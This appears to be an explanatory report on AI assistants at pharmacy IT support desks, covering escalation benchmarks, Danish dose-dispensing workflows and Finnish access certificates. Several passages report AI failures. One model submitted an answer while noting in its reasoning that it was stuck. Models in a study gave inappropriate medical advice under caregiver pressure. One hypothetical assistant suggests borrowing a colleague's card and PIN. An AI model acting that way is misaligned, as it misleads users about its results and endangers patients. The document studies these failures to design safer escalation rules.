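She rated each conversation herself from 1 to 5 on six qualities. To rate accuracy, she compared the answer with the solution in the original ticket.

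| Quality | Average score |
|---|---|
| Terminology | 4.23 |
| Clarity | 4.20 |
| Structure | 4.16 |
| Escalation | 4.09 |
| Accuracy | 3.78 |
| Helpfulness | 3.25 |

The assistant was better at writing than at solving problems. It scored 4 or 5 for accuracy on 62 queries, 3 on 27, and 1 or 2 on the remaining 11. A score of 3 typically meant that the answer was broadly right but lacked an important detail or a check.

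An assistant can score low on helpfulness because it followed the rules. In access and certificates, helpfulness averaged only 2.78, but escalation averaged 4.67, the joint highest of any category. An assistant that correctly refuses to diagnose an expired certificate loses marks for helpfulness because it leaves the pharmacist without a solution for the moment.

The thesis also gives an overall score of 3.64, which is best ignored. The six averages in the table have a mean of 3.95, and you get 3.64 only if you include the average number of prompts per conversation, 1.78, as a seventh score. An assistant that needed more prompts to solve the same problem would then get a higher overall score.

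The test was easier than real work in two ways. Ståhlberg based the queries on past tickets, changing the wording but keeping the technical problems, so the assistant could often find a similar case and its solution in its source material. Real pharmacies also often add or correct facts over several messages, which her queries only partly reproduced.

Ståhlberg set the criteria, configured the assistant, wrote the queries and judged the answers herself. She acknowledges that a panel of raters would have been more reliable. No supporter answered the same 100 queries, so there is no human baseline for accuracy or for recognising which cases to pass on.

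### Handover decisions by category

For each category, Ståhlberg reports how often the assistant made the right decision about escalation. She chose the queries in proportion to the tickets, so the number in each category follows from its share of the tickets. For example, there are five for dose dispensing and nine for access and certificates. The average scores in the thesis fit these numbers. The intervals below show how uncertain such small counts are.

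| Category | Correct decisions | Implied count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 100% | 6 of 6 | 54–100% |
| Network and connectivity | 100% | 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| Access and certificates | 89% | 8 of 9 | 52–100% |
| Dose dispensing | 40% | 2 of 5 | 5–85% |

If the assistant were equally good at dose dispensing and access, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the gap is only weak evidence that dose dispensing is especially difficult for the assistant. The dose dispensing result is still strong evidence against letting the assistant decide alone when to hand over such cases, because even the top of the interval, 85%, is far too low for questions that can affect what a patient takes.

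The percentages combine missed and needless escalations, so they are hard to use in the formula. Ståhlberg writes that the assistant tried to solve some medication queries it should have handed over, but immediately handed over similar ones. At least one of the three wrong decisions in dose dispensing was therefore a missed escalation, and perhaps all three were.

Contradictions in the thesis make the rates for some other categories uncertain. According to the text, between 80% and 89% of billing decisions were correct, but a figure caption gives 100%. The text also describes device issues as the only category in which no query required a human, while another caption lists it among those with the highest share of such queries. The assistant seems to have made two wrong decisions out of 11 in this category. It escalated two printer or scanner queries unnecessarily if the text is right, but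 may have failed to escalate two that needed a supporter if the caption is right.

Ståhlberg also found a few answers, spread over most of the categories, that scored low on all three of accuracy, helpfulness and escalation. The assistant had given poor instructions and had not handed the case over, which is what escalation rules are meant to prevent. She calls these answers exceptions, but 100 queries are too few to estimate their frequency precisely.

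### Whether newer models know when to ask

Ståhlberg's results describe one assistant in late 2025, and models have improved much since then. In 2026, several groups tested whether language models identify cases that need a human, but none tested pharmacy support.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of its programming and database tasks. The models could ask a simulated human for the missing facts, but first had to notice that they were missing. On the database tasks, the four models solved 86–91% when they had all the information, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. When they had to ask for it, they solved 5–39%. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 only 23%. In some of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted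 an answer.

On the leaderboard that Scale Labs publishes for this benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scores 65.32 and Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67. Both newer models beat the best results from April, in how well they asked and in how many tasks they solved by asking. This rapid progress weakens any claim that language models can't recognise what they don't know. But the benchmark covers only part of what a support desk needs, because a support assistant must sometimes hand over the whole case, whereas a programmer's model asks for a fact and then finishes the job itself.

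Models also differ in how readily they hand a case to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models predictions to make, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, then let it act on its prediction or hand the decision to a human. From the answers, they estimated the level of accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its cases, which was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-mini would act on predictions that were little better than chance, while the smaller GPT-5-nano often handed over decisions that were very likely right. A company that switches to a cheaper version of the same model could therefore change how often its assistant hands over cases, even if it keeps the same rules.

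DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong decision carried four times the penalty of a handover, and also let it reason for longer. It then made the choice with the lower penalty in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7%. They also trained another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to calculate the expected penalty step by step, and it made almost no mistakes, even on a type of task that was not in its training data. But when they stopped telling it how accurate the prediction was, it used a made-up figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and was right in only 48–68% of cases at the same penalty ratio of four.

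This experiment separates applying the threshold from estimating *p*, the probability that the assistant's diagnosis is wrong. A model can learn to apply the threshold almost perfectly, but it still needs a good estimate of *p*. An assistant that can't see whether a certificate has expired has little basis for that estimate, so better arithmetic won't help it much.

In the study closest to pharmacy work, Zheng and colleagues wrote 400 short healthcare cases, such as a request to renew a prescription, and had five models choose whether to answer, ask a question, decline or hand over to a human. The versions of each case differed in one respect: a fact was missing, an outdated summary followed the correct information, two sources disagreed, or a danger sign arrived late. The best model chose an acceptable action in 97% of the straightforward versions but missed 32% of the required escalations,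 while the others missed between 46% and 97%.

These were small models that can run on a laptop, and a single author decided which action was correct, without review by clinicians, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. How the models failed is more informative. When a case required a human, Llama-3.2-3B asked a clarifying question 70% of the time and handed over only 10% of the time. In one case, a patient who wanted more of a thyroid medicine mentioned palpitations, tremor and weight loss. Gemma-3-4B correctly identified these as signs of too much thyroid hormone, but then asked a question instead of alerting anyone.

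The models' own confidence was almost useless as a warning because it averaged between 83% and 95% and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. When Zheng and colleagues tried to build an escalation rule from confidence alone, the best version changed none of the models' decisions. A written instruction to look for missing or conflicting facts, and to treat missed escalations as the worse error, clearly helped two of the models. But it made Gemma-3-4B miss 48% of the required escalations instead of 36%, because the model became more likely to ask questions.

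*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports more encouraging results for an assistant that questions customers and routes them to the right team. More than 90% of its handovers were justified, and it handed over more than 90% of the cases that required it. An assistant built and tuned for one kind of triage can evidently do much better than a small general model with a list of instructions. But it may still miss almost one in ten of the cases that need a human, which is acceptable for many billing questions but not for questions about doses.

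### Rules outside the model

A program outside the model can check each case and override the model's decision. Zheng and colleagues built one that searched the text for phrases suggesting danger, contradictions or missing information. It cut missed escalations to 12–24%, depending on the model. But it also escalated 7–17% of the cases whose reference answer was not to escalate, although escalating was also acceptable in some of these.

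The program worked much less well when the wording changed. They rewrote 30 phrases that it recognised, for instance replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea", and it recognised none of the new versions. It also raised false alarms, such as when the pattern for a numb arm matched the words "pharmacy, lot number". Word lists would probably be even less reliable in Finnish, where most words change form according to their role in the sentence.

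Software that compares meanings instead of exact words recovered nine of the ten rewritten danger signs, but only six of the ten contradictions and three of the ten references to missing information. The test contained no harmless phrases, so it did not measure how often such software would raise false alarms. The results suggest that a company can automate the detection of danger signs more easily than the detection of missing information.

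An escalation rule is more reliable if it doesn't depend on how a question is worded. If an employee opens the support chat from the dose dispensing screen, the program can use that location to send her question to a human before the model writes anything, whatever words she uses. A company can also withhold tools from the assistant. If the assistant's account can't change user roles, it can't give the wrong person access by itself, even if it misunderstands its instructions, although it could still persuade a human to make the change.

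*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a control of this kind on simulated customer service in regulated fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare. The model could prepare a change, but only the surrounding program could carry it out, and only after the customer had confirmed the details. Seven models reached the right outcome in 69% of 840 runs, but they also followed every required step, such as telling the customer about a deadline or a right, in only 14% of the runs. A single failed requirement was enough to fail a run, and a language model did part of the grading.

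The control was a fixed rule, so it guaranteed the confirmation but had little effect on steps it didn't cover. When Yu and colleagues left out the checks that concerned the control itself, GPT-5.4 passed both tests in 20.8% of cases with the control and 18.3% without it, a difference well within chance.

It therefore helps to go through a task step by step and decide where an error would do harm. Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026), in *Medication counseling with large language models*, did this for a Finnish prototype that advises pharmacy customers on emergency contraceptive pills. Each step of the conversation has a written goal, a risk level from 1 to 5, a test of whether it succeeded and instructions for handling errors. When a customer mentions an illness, the language model translates her everyday words into the category used in the pharmacy's data, and a separate tool checks a fixed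 table for pills that are unsafe for her. Sabel and colleagues have not yet reported a formal evaluation, and they noticed during development that the system could still skip a step when the conversation departed from the plan.

An escalation rule should specify what happens next as well as what triggers it. An invented example for the Pharmadata desk is: "Any question from the dose dispensing screen goes to the supporter on duty for dose dispensing, with the employee's message and the error code but no draft answer. The employee is told when to expect a reply, and to call the prescriber if the patient will need the medicine sooner." If the rule were only "escalate to support", the question could stay in a general queue until Monday.

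### Ståhlberg's three repairs

After the test, Ståhlberg proposed three changes to the rules. She did not rerun the 100 queries with the changes in place, so their effect is unknown.

**Hand over at any doubt about medication.** The assistant would immediately hand over to a human whenever it was uncertain about dose dispensing, prescription handling or another task involving medicines. Favoring handover is right, but the rule works only if the assistant notices its own doubt, and its most dangerous answers are the ones it gives without any. A company could make the rule stricter by dropping the uncertainty condition and sending every question about dose dispensing to a human, except for specific tasks it has tested and exempted, such as explaining how to print a delivery list.

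**Handover after one failed clarification.** The assistant could ask the user one question, and would have to pass the case on if her aim was still unclear. A program can enforce a version of this rule by counting the assistant's questions, but the limit would also interrupt some conversations that were going well. Reporting had the highest accuracy of any category in the test but needed the most prompts, 2.5 on average. A company might therefore allow two questions about a report and one about access. It should allow none about danger signs, because the small models in Zheng and colleagues' test often asked a question when they should have alerted someone.

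**The assistant should hand over any question that needs a system check**, meaning one that depends on logs, devices, certificates, connections or permissions, as long as the assistant can't read them. This is difficult because users report symptoms, and the assistant has to realise that "I can't log in" might involve a certificate. Supporters could list the symptoms whose possible causes only a system check can tell apart. The program would then hand over every case with one of those symptoms, perhaps after the assistant had suggested a harmless first step such as restarting the computer.

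Strict escalation rules need not overwhelm the support desk. Dose dispensing, prescription handling, access and certificates, and network problems together made up 28% of Pharmadata's tickets, or about 50 of the 180 per working day. If the assistant handed over all of these, it could still try to answer the other 130. Some of those would also need a human, particularly in the large miscellaneous category. But supporters already handle all 180, so even under strict rules the assistant would reduce their work if it answered a fair share of the 130 correctly.

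## Dose dispensing: when a software question becomes a clinical one

Ståhlberg's assistant did poorly at escalating dose dispensing questions, so a company should let its own assistant answer only a few kinds of these questions, on which it has been tested. To choose them, the company has to know what happens between the doctor's decision and the pouch. The workflow below is Danish because Danish authorities publish detailed guidance on this. A Finnish desk such as Pharmadata's would need its own version, because its programs, deadlines and legal rules differ.

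### From prescription to pouch

The doctor decides whether a patient's treatment is stable enough for dose dispensing, and the patient must consent. MedCom's *En national håndbog* (2025), a handbook on dose-dispensed medicine, explains that the doctor then enters an order and a "dose prescription" in the Shared Medication Record. The order states the medicine and the dose, while the prescription, valid for up to two years, only tells the pharmacy to pack that medicine in pouches. To change the dose, the doctor edits only the order.

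If the doctor has written only an ordinary prescription, pharmacy staff can convert it into a dose prescription. According to Sundhedsdatastyrelsen, the record calculates the new expiry date from the prescribed amount. It can't do this if the doctor typed the dose as free text, so staff have to work out the date themselves.

The pharmacy that will hand out the medicine sets up a dose card listing what goes into each pouch. If the order is only for "twice a day", staff choose the times. Sundhedsdatastyrelsen's *Vejledning Testfunktionalitet på FMK-online, herunder dosisdispenseringsflow på apotek* (2025) describes these steps in a test version of the record that works like the pharmacies' programs. A yellow exclamation mark appears beside a medicine if staff haven't planned when the patient takes it, or if the packing pharmacy doesn't stock it.

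Once the card is complete, an employee marks the period as ready for packing. One of the few pharmacies that pack pouches fills a 14-day roll and sends it to the first pharmacy, which compares it with the card and gives it to the patient or to the municipal staff who help the patient at home.

Søgaard (2024) reports in *Dosispakket medicin*, a presentation for people who support users of the record, that each roll goes through three checks before the municipality receives it. Municipal staff therefore no longer have to check rolls on arrival. Søgaard doesn't say how many errors the three checks miss. The packing machine follows the orders in the record, so even a perfect machine would pack a wrong order as written. Comparing the tablets with the card can reveal a wrong tablet, but it can't show that the order itself was wrong.

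Danish law also requires a broader check. Under Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om recepter og dosisdispensering af lægemidler*, the regulation on prescriptions, pharmacies must organise their work so that someone judges whether the strength and dose are correct. A pharmacist making this check can question an unusual dose but is unlikely to notice when a normal dose is out of date.

### Where a wrong instruction would surface

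The table follows five wrong instructions through this workflow. The last column is inferred from the guidance, not from measurements.

| Wrong instruction from the support desk | What could still stop the error |
|---|---|
| "Enter two tablets" when the order says one | The record flags the mismatch, if the doctor entered the dose in a structured form |
| "Choose evening" for a medicine that the patient should take in the morning | The pharmacist's judgement, if the order gives no time |
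| "Move the start date" to get rid of an error message | The patient or home-care staff, when the old roll runs out |
| "Put packing on hold" when only one medicine should stop | The patient or home-care staff, when no new roll arrives |
| "It will come with the next roll" when the change can't wait | Someone who asks the doctor |

The last instruction is the most dangerous because the patient keeps taking the old dose even though both rolls pass every check. The current roll matches the order that applied when the machine packed it, and the next roll will match the new one. Errors on the dose card are easier to stop before packing, but if one gets through, a wrong morning tablet will be in 14 pouches.

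### Changes and holds

Whenever a doctor changes an order, she must decide whether the change takes effect at once or with the next roll. MedCom describes this as a medical judgement. The record shows the deadline for changes to the next roll, but not whether the patient can safely wait for that roll.

If the change can't wait, the doctor contacts the pharmacy, normally by telephone. The pharmacy can make an "acute" roll to replace the current one, or a supplementary roll with the extra tablets. If it learns of the change before 11 am on a weekday, it can deliver either roll within 24 hours, though delivery may take up to 72. The doctor can also write an ordinary prescription to cover the gap, or ask municipal staff to remove a tablet from the pouches if they can identify it with certainty.

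Stopping a medicine is easy to get wrong because the record has two similar functions. "Pause" stops a single medicine, while "hold" stops the whole roll. During a hold, the pharmacy can't use the dose prescriptions to hand out ordinary packages either, so a patient who still needs the medicines must get new prescriptions. Sundhedsdatastyrelsen's *Vejledning Dosisdispensering i FMK-online for læger* (2022) notes that a hold also turns off the warning that normally appears when a doctor changes a medicine that goes into the pouches.

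A pharmacy employee with access to the hold button isn't always allowed to use it. MedCom lists pharmacy employees among those with the right to hold and restart packing. But under the regulation published by Retsinformation, pharmacy staff may put packing on hold only if pharmacy staff started it and the patient consents, and they must inform the prescriber immediately. An AI assistant with access to user permissions could wrongly conclude that an employee may hold packing because her account allows it, even when these conditions aren't met.

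### Four questions from the pharmacy

| Question | What the assistant can explain | What a human must settle |
|---|---|---|
| "Where do I print the dose card?" | The whole answer | Nothing |
| "Why did the system reject my packing order?" | What the error message means | Whether the remedy changes what the patient takes |
| "How do I pause the pouches? He has gone into hospital." | The difference between "pause" and "hold" | Whether packing should stop, and how he gets his medicines |
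| "The tablet strength has changed. Can it go into the next roll?" | Where the record shows the deadline | Whether the dose has changed, and whether the change can wait |

An order may be rejected for a purely technical reason. For example, the test version of the record rejects a period whose start date has passed, and the employee can correct the date. But a medicine may also be missing from the roll because its dose prescription has expired. The record sends the doctor a renewal request about 40 days in advance, but if she declines it, nobody else gets a message unless she selects one particular reason. A medicine can also be missing because the pharmacy asked the doctor about a shortage and got no answer. MedCom warns that the treatment then stops unintentionally.

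Another cause, according to Søgaard, is that some doctors enter an end date for a treatment to remind themselves to see the patient again, although they don't want the treatment to stop. If an employee asks why a tablet is missing, "the order ended on Friday" is a correct answer about the software. It sounds final, but only the doctor knows whether she meant to end the treatment.

When a patient is admitted to hospital, MedCom's default is to leave packing active unless a doctor sees a reason to put it on hold. Someone who asks how to stop the pouches is assuming that they should be stopped. If an assistant only lists the steps for a hold, it answers the question without anyone having decided whether a hold is needed.

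The question about tablet strength shows why wording isn't enough to identify a clinical question. In one of MedCom's examples, 40 mg tablets of Furix, a diuretic, are out of stock. The doctor changes the order from one 40 mg tablet each morning to two 20 mg tablets, starting with the next roll. The daily dose stays the same, so the patient can safely finish the current roll. Suppose instead that the doctor has halved the dose to one 20 mg tablet because the patient keeps getting dizzy. An employee could send the same message: "Furix has changed from 40 to 20 mg. Can it go into the next roll?" But if the change waits for the next roll, the patient takes twice the intended dose every day until it arrives.

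Even a question about where to find the button for replacing a prescription can be clinical. Sundhedsdatastyrelsen explains that pharmacy staff use this function to change the dose on a prescription, for instance when the doctor has made an obvious mistake and can't issue a new one.

Official documents can mislead an assistant too. FMK National Klinisk Brugergruppe's *Best Practice på FMK* (2026) tells doctors to cancel existing prescriptions whenever they switch to another product, even within the same order. In MedCom's Furix example, however, the doctor doesn't need to issue a new dose prescription. The two rules probably concern different kinds of prescription, since a dose prescription doesn't state the dose. But an assistant that retrieved only the general rule might tell the pharmacy that the doctor must cancel the prescription. If the doctor cancelled it without issuing a new one,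 the medicine would be missing from the next roll.

### How language models answer dosing questions

An assistant that recognised the Furix question as clinical might still try to answer it. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models handle simpler dosing questions. Its benchmark, DoseBench, contains 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most from Reddit. Two annotators used American product labels to decide whether each proposed dose was permitted, prohibited or impossible to judge because information was missing. Eight models answered every question five times, and each model's most common answer counted.

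The models answered 44.8–62.2% of the questions correctly. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 49.6%. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited doses. GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because it checked the daily total but not the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

Kousar and colleagues also tried giving the models a checklist of things to consider or a sheet of facts from the product labels. The table shows the results for the two newest models.

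| Model and help given | Correct | Prohibited doses approved | Missing information recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no help | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, drug facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, no help | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, drug facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |

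The drug facts made all eight models more accurate, but six of them became worse at recognising that information was missing. This matters for a support desk because an assistant that searches manuals also gives the model relevant facts. A page of correct rules about the next roll may make the Furix question look answerable, even though the employee hasn't said whether the daily dose changed.

With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but it also declined to judge many questions it could have answered. That makes it a poor source of advice for someone with a headache. At a support desk, the same caution would mostly cause needless escalations, which are the less harmful error when a question concerns a dose.

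The percentages don't apply to pharmacy staff, who usually know the product and its strength and ask mainly about prescription medicines. Some of the "prohibited" doses are also debatable. The label for one paracetamol product sets a daily limit of 3,000 mg, below the general maximum of 4,000 mg, so a clinician might accept some answers that the benchmark marks as wrong. Most of the models were small or old, and none was among the strongest of late 2026. The models' difficulty with missing information is more likely to apply, because pharmacy messages also leave things out. Asking the model again wouldn't reveal the problem. GPT-5.6-terra answered each question five times, and on average 93.6% of those answers agreed with its most common one, which was often wrong.

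### When the person asking wants a particular answer

Pharmacy staff may also indicate which answer they hope to hear. At the end of a long day, someone might reasonably write, "The roll is already packed and the patient can't get a refund. Can't the new dose wait?" Language models tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, which is known as sycophancy. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such agreement harms someone else.

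In the study, models played a doctor or vet advising a caregiver about an older parent, a child or an animal, and another model wrote the caregiver's messages. In some conversations the caregiver kept asking for an option that was worse for the patient, and in neutral ones she only asked follow-up questions. The analysis covered cases in which the model's first neutral answer was appropriate.

By the fifth turn, the stated preference had raised the share of conversations with inappropriate advice by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of its first answers, but the share rose to 42.0% after one follow-up and 70.2% by the fifth turn, compared with 19.3% in neutral conversations. Appeals to practical constraints were the most effective form of pressure for every model, and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 33.9% to 65.2%.

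These figures are probably too high, because a language model also judged the answers. On a subset of the conversations, the model's judgments showed an increase of 46.7 points, while those of two medical trainees showed smaller increases of 20.0 and 16.7 points.

A pharmacy employee is in much the same position as the caregiver, since she writes the message and someone else takes the tablets. She can also cite plenty of practical constraints. But she has professional training and may well accept the first "no", whereas the simulated caregivers never gave up. The support assistant also doesn't act as a doctor, and it can hand over the case instead of defending its advice for five turns.

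A rule that hands the conversation to a person at the first message would avoid most of the pressure from caregivers. When caregivers stated a preference, all but one of the models gave inappropriate advice in only 2.3–8.1% of first answers, and every model's rate rose most after the first follow-up. Telling the model to put the patient first is less effective. In the cases about children, this instruction reduced Claude Sonnet 5's rate of inappropriate advice from 56.7% to 42.1% when the caregiver combined a preference with a persuasive style.

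### A rule set for dose dispensing

These rules extend the earlier Pharmadata desk example. They are a proposal that a company would have to test on its own cases. A program outside the model should enforce the handovers wherever it can.

1. **What the assistant may explain.** It may answer from a short list of tested topics: where to print the dose card, what a status or error message means, and where to find the deadline for changes. It must not say whether a patient can wait, or tell anyone to hold, pause, restart or replace anything.
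2. **What triggers a handover.** Every other question about dose dispensing goes to a human. So does a question on the list if the message mentions a particular patient, a medicine, a strength, a hospital stay or a missing roll. The assistant asks no clarifying questions first and writes no draft answer.
3. **Who receives it.** The supporter on duty for dose dispensing establishes the technical facts, such as whether packing is on hold and when the next roll starts.
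4. **When the supporter hands over again.** Any question about what the patient should take, how much, when, or whether a change can wait goes to the pharmacist responsible at the pharmacy. The pharmacist contacts the prescriber if the order may need to change or if nobody has decided when a change takes effect. The supporter reports facts and gives no verdict.
5. **What travels with the case.** The next person gets the employee's message word for word, the error code, the status of the roll, the deadline for changes, the start date of the next roll and any hold or pause. The supporter also notes what nobody has checked, such as how many days of medicine the patient has left. The patient's name and personal number stay out of the support chat.
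6. **When the desk is closed.** The assistant gives the opening time and tells the employee not to wait for the desk if the question concerns a medicine. She should ask the pharmacist on duty, who can call the prescriber or an on-call doctor. The case joins a queue that supporters sort by the deadline for the next roll.

Without the second handover in rule 4, a supporter could easily settle a clinical question by accident. She can see that the Furix order changed from 40 to 20 mg and that the deadline is Thursday. If she adds "so it can go into the next roll", she has made a decision that belongs to the doctor.

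Rule 6 matters most at weekends, when a pharmacy can't rely on the weekday delivery of acute rolls. An on-call doctor can write an ordinary prescription instead, which is valid for seven days in Denmark and should usually cover the time until the pharmacy can get a new roll.

Under these rules, the employee's question about whether the man's packing was running again would go to a supporter rather than get a quick "yes". The supporter would report that packing is active, that the next roll starts in, say, six days, and that the record doesn't show what he has at home. The pharmacist would then call the man and his doctor about an acute roll.

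## Certificates: controlling access to prescription systems

Deciding whether a pharmacist's login should work doesn't require clinical training, but it affects patients. If pharmacy staff can't log in, they can't fetch prescriptions, and anyone who gets in may be able to read and change them. Ståhlberg's assistant made the right handover decision on eight of nine access queries, but that is too small a sample to justify doing without a set of rules.

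### From application to revocation

A certificate ties a person's identity to a secret key, which in Finland is stored on a smart card's chip. The cardholder unlocks the key with a PIN. The system she is logging in to then checks that a trusted issuer signed the certificate, that it hasn't expired and that the issuer hasn't revoked it.

To get a Finnish professional card from the Digital and Population Data Services Agency (DVV), an applicant must have a valid right to practise recorded in a national register and show a passport or identity card at a registration point, according to Suomi.fi. Vuorensyrjä (2019) writes in *Varmennekortti ja kortinlukijaohjelmisto* that the card is valid for five years and depends on the holder's right to practise, regardless of employer.

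The card therefore shows that she is a pharmacist but doesn't show what she may do at a particular pharmacy. Kanta's *Toimikortteihin liittyvät kysymykset yksityinen sote (esim. sosiaalihuollon toimijat)*, a set of answers for private care providers, says that cardholders must arrange their role in the information system separately with their employer.

Denmark ties the certificate to the workplace. According to Sundhedsdatastyrelsen, the pharmacy owner issues it, and the national record checks it against a register of private pharmacies. The employee then chooses which pharmacy she is working for.

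A Finnish pharmacist can renew her card online only while the old one is still valid, according to the Wellbeing Services County of Vantaa and Kerava. If she misses the date, she has to visit a registration point and wait about two weeks for the post. If she loses the card, she must report it to a revocation service, which revokes her certificate before it expires. In 2019 the revocation telephone line was open day and night, while the advice line closed on Sundays.

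Software certificates expire too. A server certificate identifies a pharmacy's technical connection to the national services, and Kanta makes the operator of that connection responsible for keeping it current. According to DVV, new certificates used to last 12 months. Since March 2026 they have lasted six, and the limit will fall to three months in 2027 and six weeks in 2029. An operator that used to renew once a year will then have to renew about eight times a year.

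DVV now offers automatic renewal, in which a program on the server fetches the next certificate before the old one expires. Requiring a person to approve each renewal would add little protection, because somebody already decided to trust the server when it got its first certificate. It would mainly create a risk that someone forgets to approve one of the eight renewals each year.

### What stops when a certificate fails

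A card can stop working before its expiry date. Pirinen (2026), in *Ajankohtaista DVV:llä*, announced that a batch of older Finnish cards would stop working on 4 December 2026 because the security certification of their chip was ending. Some of them had expiry dates as late as June 2030. An assistant that relied only on the expiry date would have wrongly told an employee that her card was fine.

The batch included personnel cards, which pharmacy staff without a professional qualification carry, and operator cards, which a software supplier's representatives carry. It excluded the 304,853 professional cards then in use. A supplier's support worker could therefore lose her access on the same day that pharmacy staff call her about losing theirs.

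A login can also fail when nothing is wrong with the card. From the afternoon of 23 June 2026 until noon the next day, some users couldn't identify themselves with health care cards in Suomi.fi e-Identification, a shared login service. Suomi.fi (2026) traced the problem to a network connection at the government's IT centre, so ordering a new card would not have helped.

heise online's *Issuing and signing e-prescriptions disrupted for many* reported that a fault at the card provider Medisign disrupted the signing and redeeming of electronic prescriptions in Germany. During a Medisign fault, KVN, an association of doctors in Lower Saxony, told practices they could prescribe on paper instead, according to its *Aktuelle Störungen der TI-Infrastruktur*. Paper prescriptions help when a doctor can't sign electronically, but they don't help a pharmacy retrieve a prescription that has already been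 sent. Neither source gives the number of patients who left without their medicine, so we can't tell from them how much harm these failures do.

### Access wrongly granted, access wrongly refused

If a supporter gives the wrong person a working login to the Danish record, that person can open a customer's medicine card after ticking a box to say that the customer consents. The login is therefore the main barrier. They can also mark a prescription as completed when nobody has handed out the medicine, and only the pharmacy group that closed the prescription can reopen it. The system logs every lookup and shows it to the patient, but only after the person has read the record.

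If the desk wrongly refuses someone access, she notices at once and complains. The desk can fully correct the mistake, but patients wait until it does. Programs can also lose access by mistake. An employee can delete an entry from a Danish pharmacy's list of approved system certificates with one click. If she deletes the wrong one, the batch runs for dose dispensing may fail while everyone at the counter can still log in.

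New access should therefore wait for proof, however long it takes, but lost access needs to be restored quickly. If a desk holds both kinds of request in one queue until a human can review them, someone locked out at ten on Saturday morning could wait until eight on Monday, and 46 hours is far too long.

Governments have had to weigh the same two errors. In November 2017, Estonia blocked the certificates of 760,000 identity cards because of a security flaw, although there were no known cases of identity theft. The health minister called this "the only conceivable option" for protecting health data and warned of disruption in hospitals (id.ee, 2017). To limit the disruption, the government served about 35,000 essential users first, including doctors. According to ERR News' *Ratas*, about 180,000 cards had been updated within a week of the block, roughly 80% of them remotely.

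When Germany changed the encryption on its professional cards, thousands of doctors and pharmacists were not going to get new cards in time, so the national agency let the old ones run for another six months, until 30 June 2026 (heise online, *Misconfiguration*, 2026). Some older cards also had a vulnerable chip. SHC+Care, a provider with a commercial interest in selling cards, argued that stopping all issuance for months would have "massively endangered" the supply of cards and so the running of medical practices, according to heise online's *Exchange campaign is a sign of non-functioning technology* (2026).

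Estonia and Germany chose differently partly because they faced different threats. Estonia's authorities judged that theft had become a real danger, while Germany's saw no acute risk. A support desk should leave decisions of this size to the issuer, but it can prepare as Estonia did by deciding in advance who gets help first and what people can safely do for themselves.

### Which tasks need a check

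Ståhlberg found that the access and certificates category was poorly suited to automation overall, but that password resets within it went well because the procedure is stable and the assistant doesn't need to look anything up. Sorting by task therefore makes more sense than sorting by category.

| Task | Check required | Who or what can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the guide to renewing a card | None | Assistant |
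| Start a self-service password reset | Identity, by the reset portal | Assistant gives the link; the portal does the rest |
| Say whether a certificate is valid | System | Supporter, or a program with read access |
| Change an employee's permissions | System and identity | Manager decides; supporter makes the change |
| Issue a professional card | Identity and right to practise | Registration point and DVV |
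| Revoke a lost card | Identity, as far as time allows | Revocation service |

In the second row, the assistant must not itself be able to reset the password or change the telephone number or email address that the portal uses to check identity. If it can, it has taken over the identity check without anyone deciding that it should.

Even when employees use the assistant only to find a guide, its wording can mislead them. Ståhlberg scored its terminology at 3.78 for access and certificates, well below its overall average, and found that it generalised or misused technical terms. Finnish health care has professional cards, personnel cards, operator cards and replacement cards, and an employee who asks for the wrong one may make the trip for nothing. A company would do better to have the assistant show a fixed, approved text for each card type than to let it describe the cards in its own words.

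### A pharmacy locked out on a Saturday

A rule that certificate problems must go to a human doesn't help when nobody is available to handle them. For example, if the only pharmacist on duty finds at ten on Saturday morning that the reader doesn't respond to her card, and the support desk is closed until Monday, she has to wait until then for help.

The assistant can help immediately without giving anyone new access. It can suggest another reader or workstation, link to the status pages of the national services, and ask whether a colleague can log in with her own card, to tell whether the card or the connection is broken.

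The model must not suggest that she borrow a colleague's card and PIN. A model trying to help might well suggest this, and it would probably work, but the record would then show her colleague's signature on every medicine she handed out.

If her chip has failed, an on-call support person couldn't fix it either. She needs a replacement card, which lasts up to three months. Suomi.fi's *Healthcare replacement cards* says that staff at a registration point have to activate the card, and tells registration points to keep enough blank cards in stock. Suomi.fi sends pharmacy staff to "the pharmacy's own registration point" for a first card, so some pharmacies may be able to replace the card themselves if someone trained to activate cards works on Saturdays. The pharmacy owner has to decide on that staffing before a card fails.

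Patients still need their medicine during an outage, so the assistant should give the pharmacist her pharmacy's written outage procedure straight away, rather than after troubleshooting the card reader has failed. Finnish prescriptions are kept in a central store, so another pharmacy can usually retrieve them unless the fault is in the store itself.

On-call support is worth paying for when the support worker can fix the fault. If the software company runs the pharmacy's connection and its server certificate has expired, nobody at the pharmacy can work, and only the company can fix the problem.

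### A caller who says she is a pharmacist

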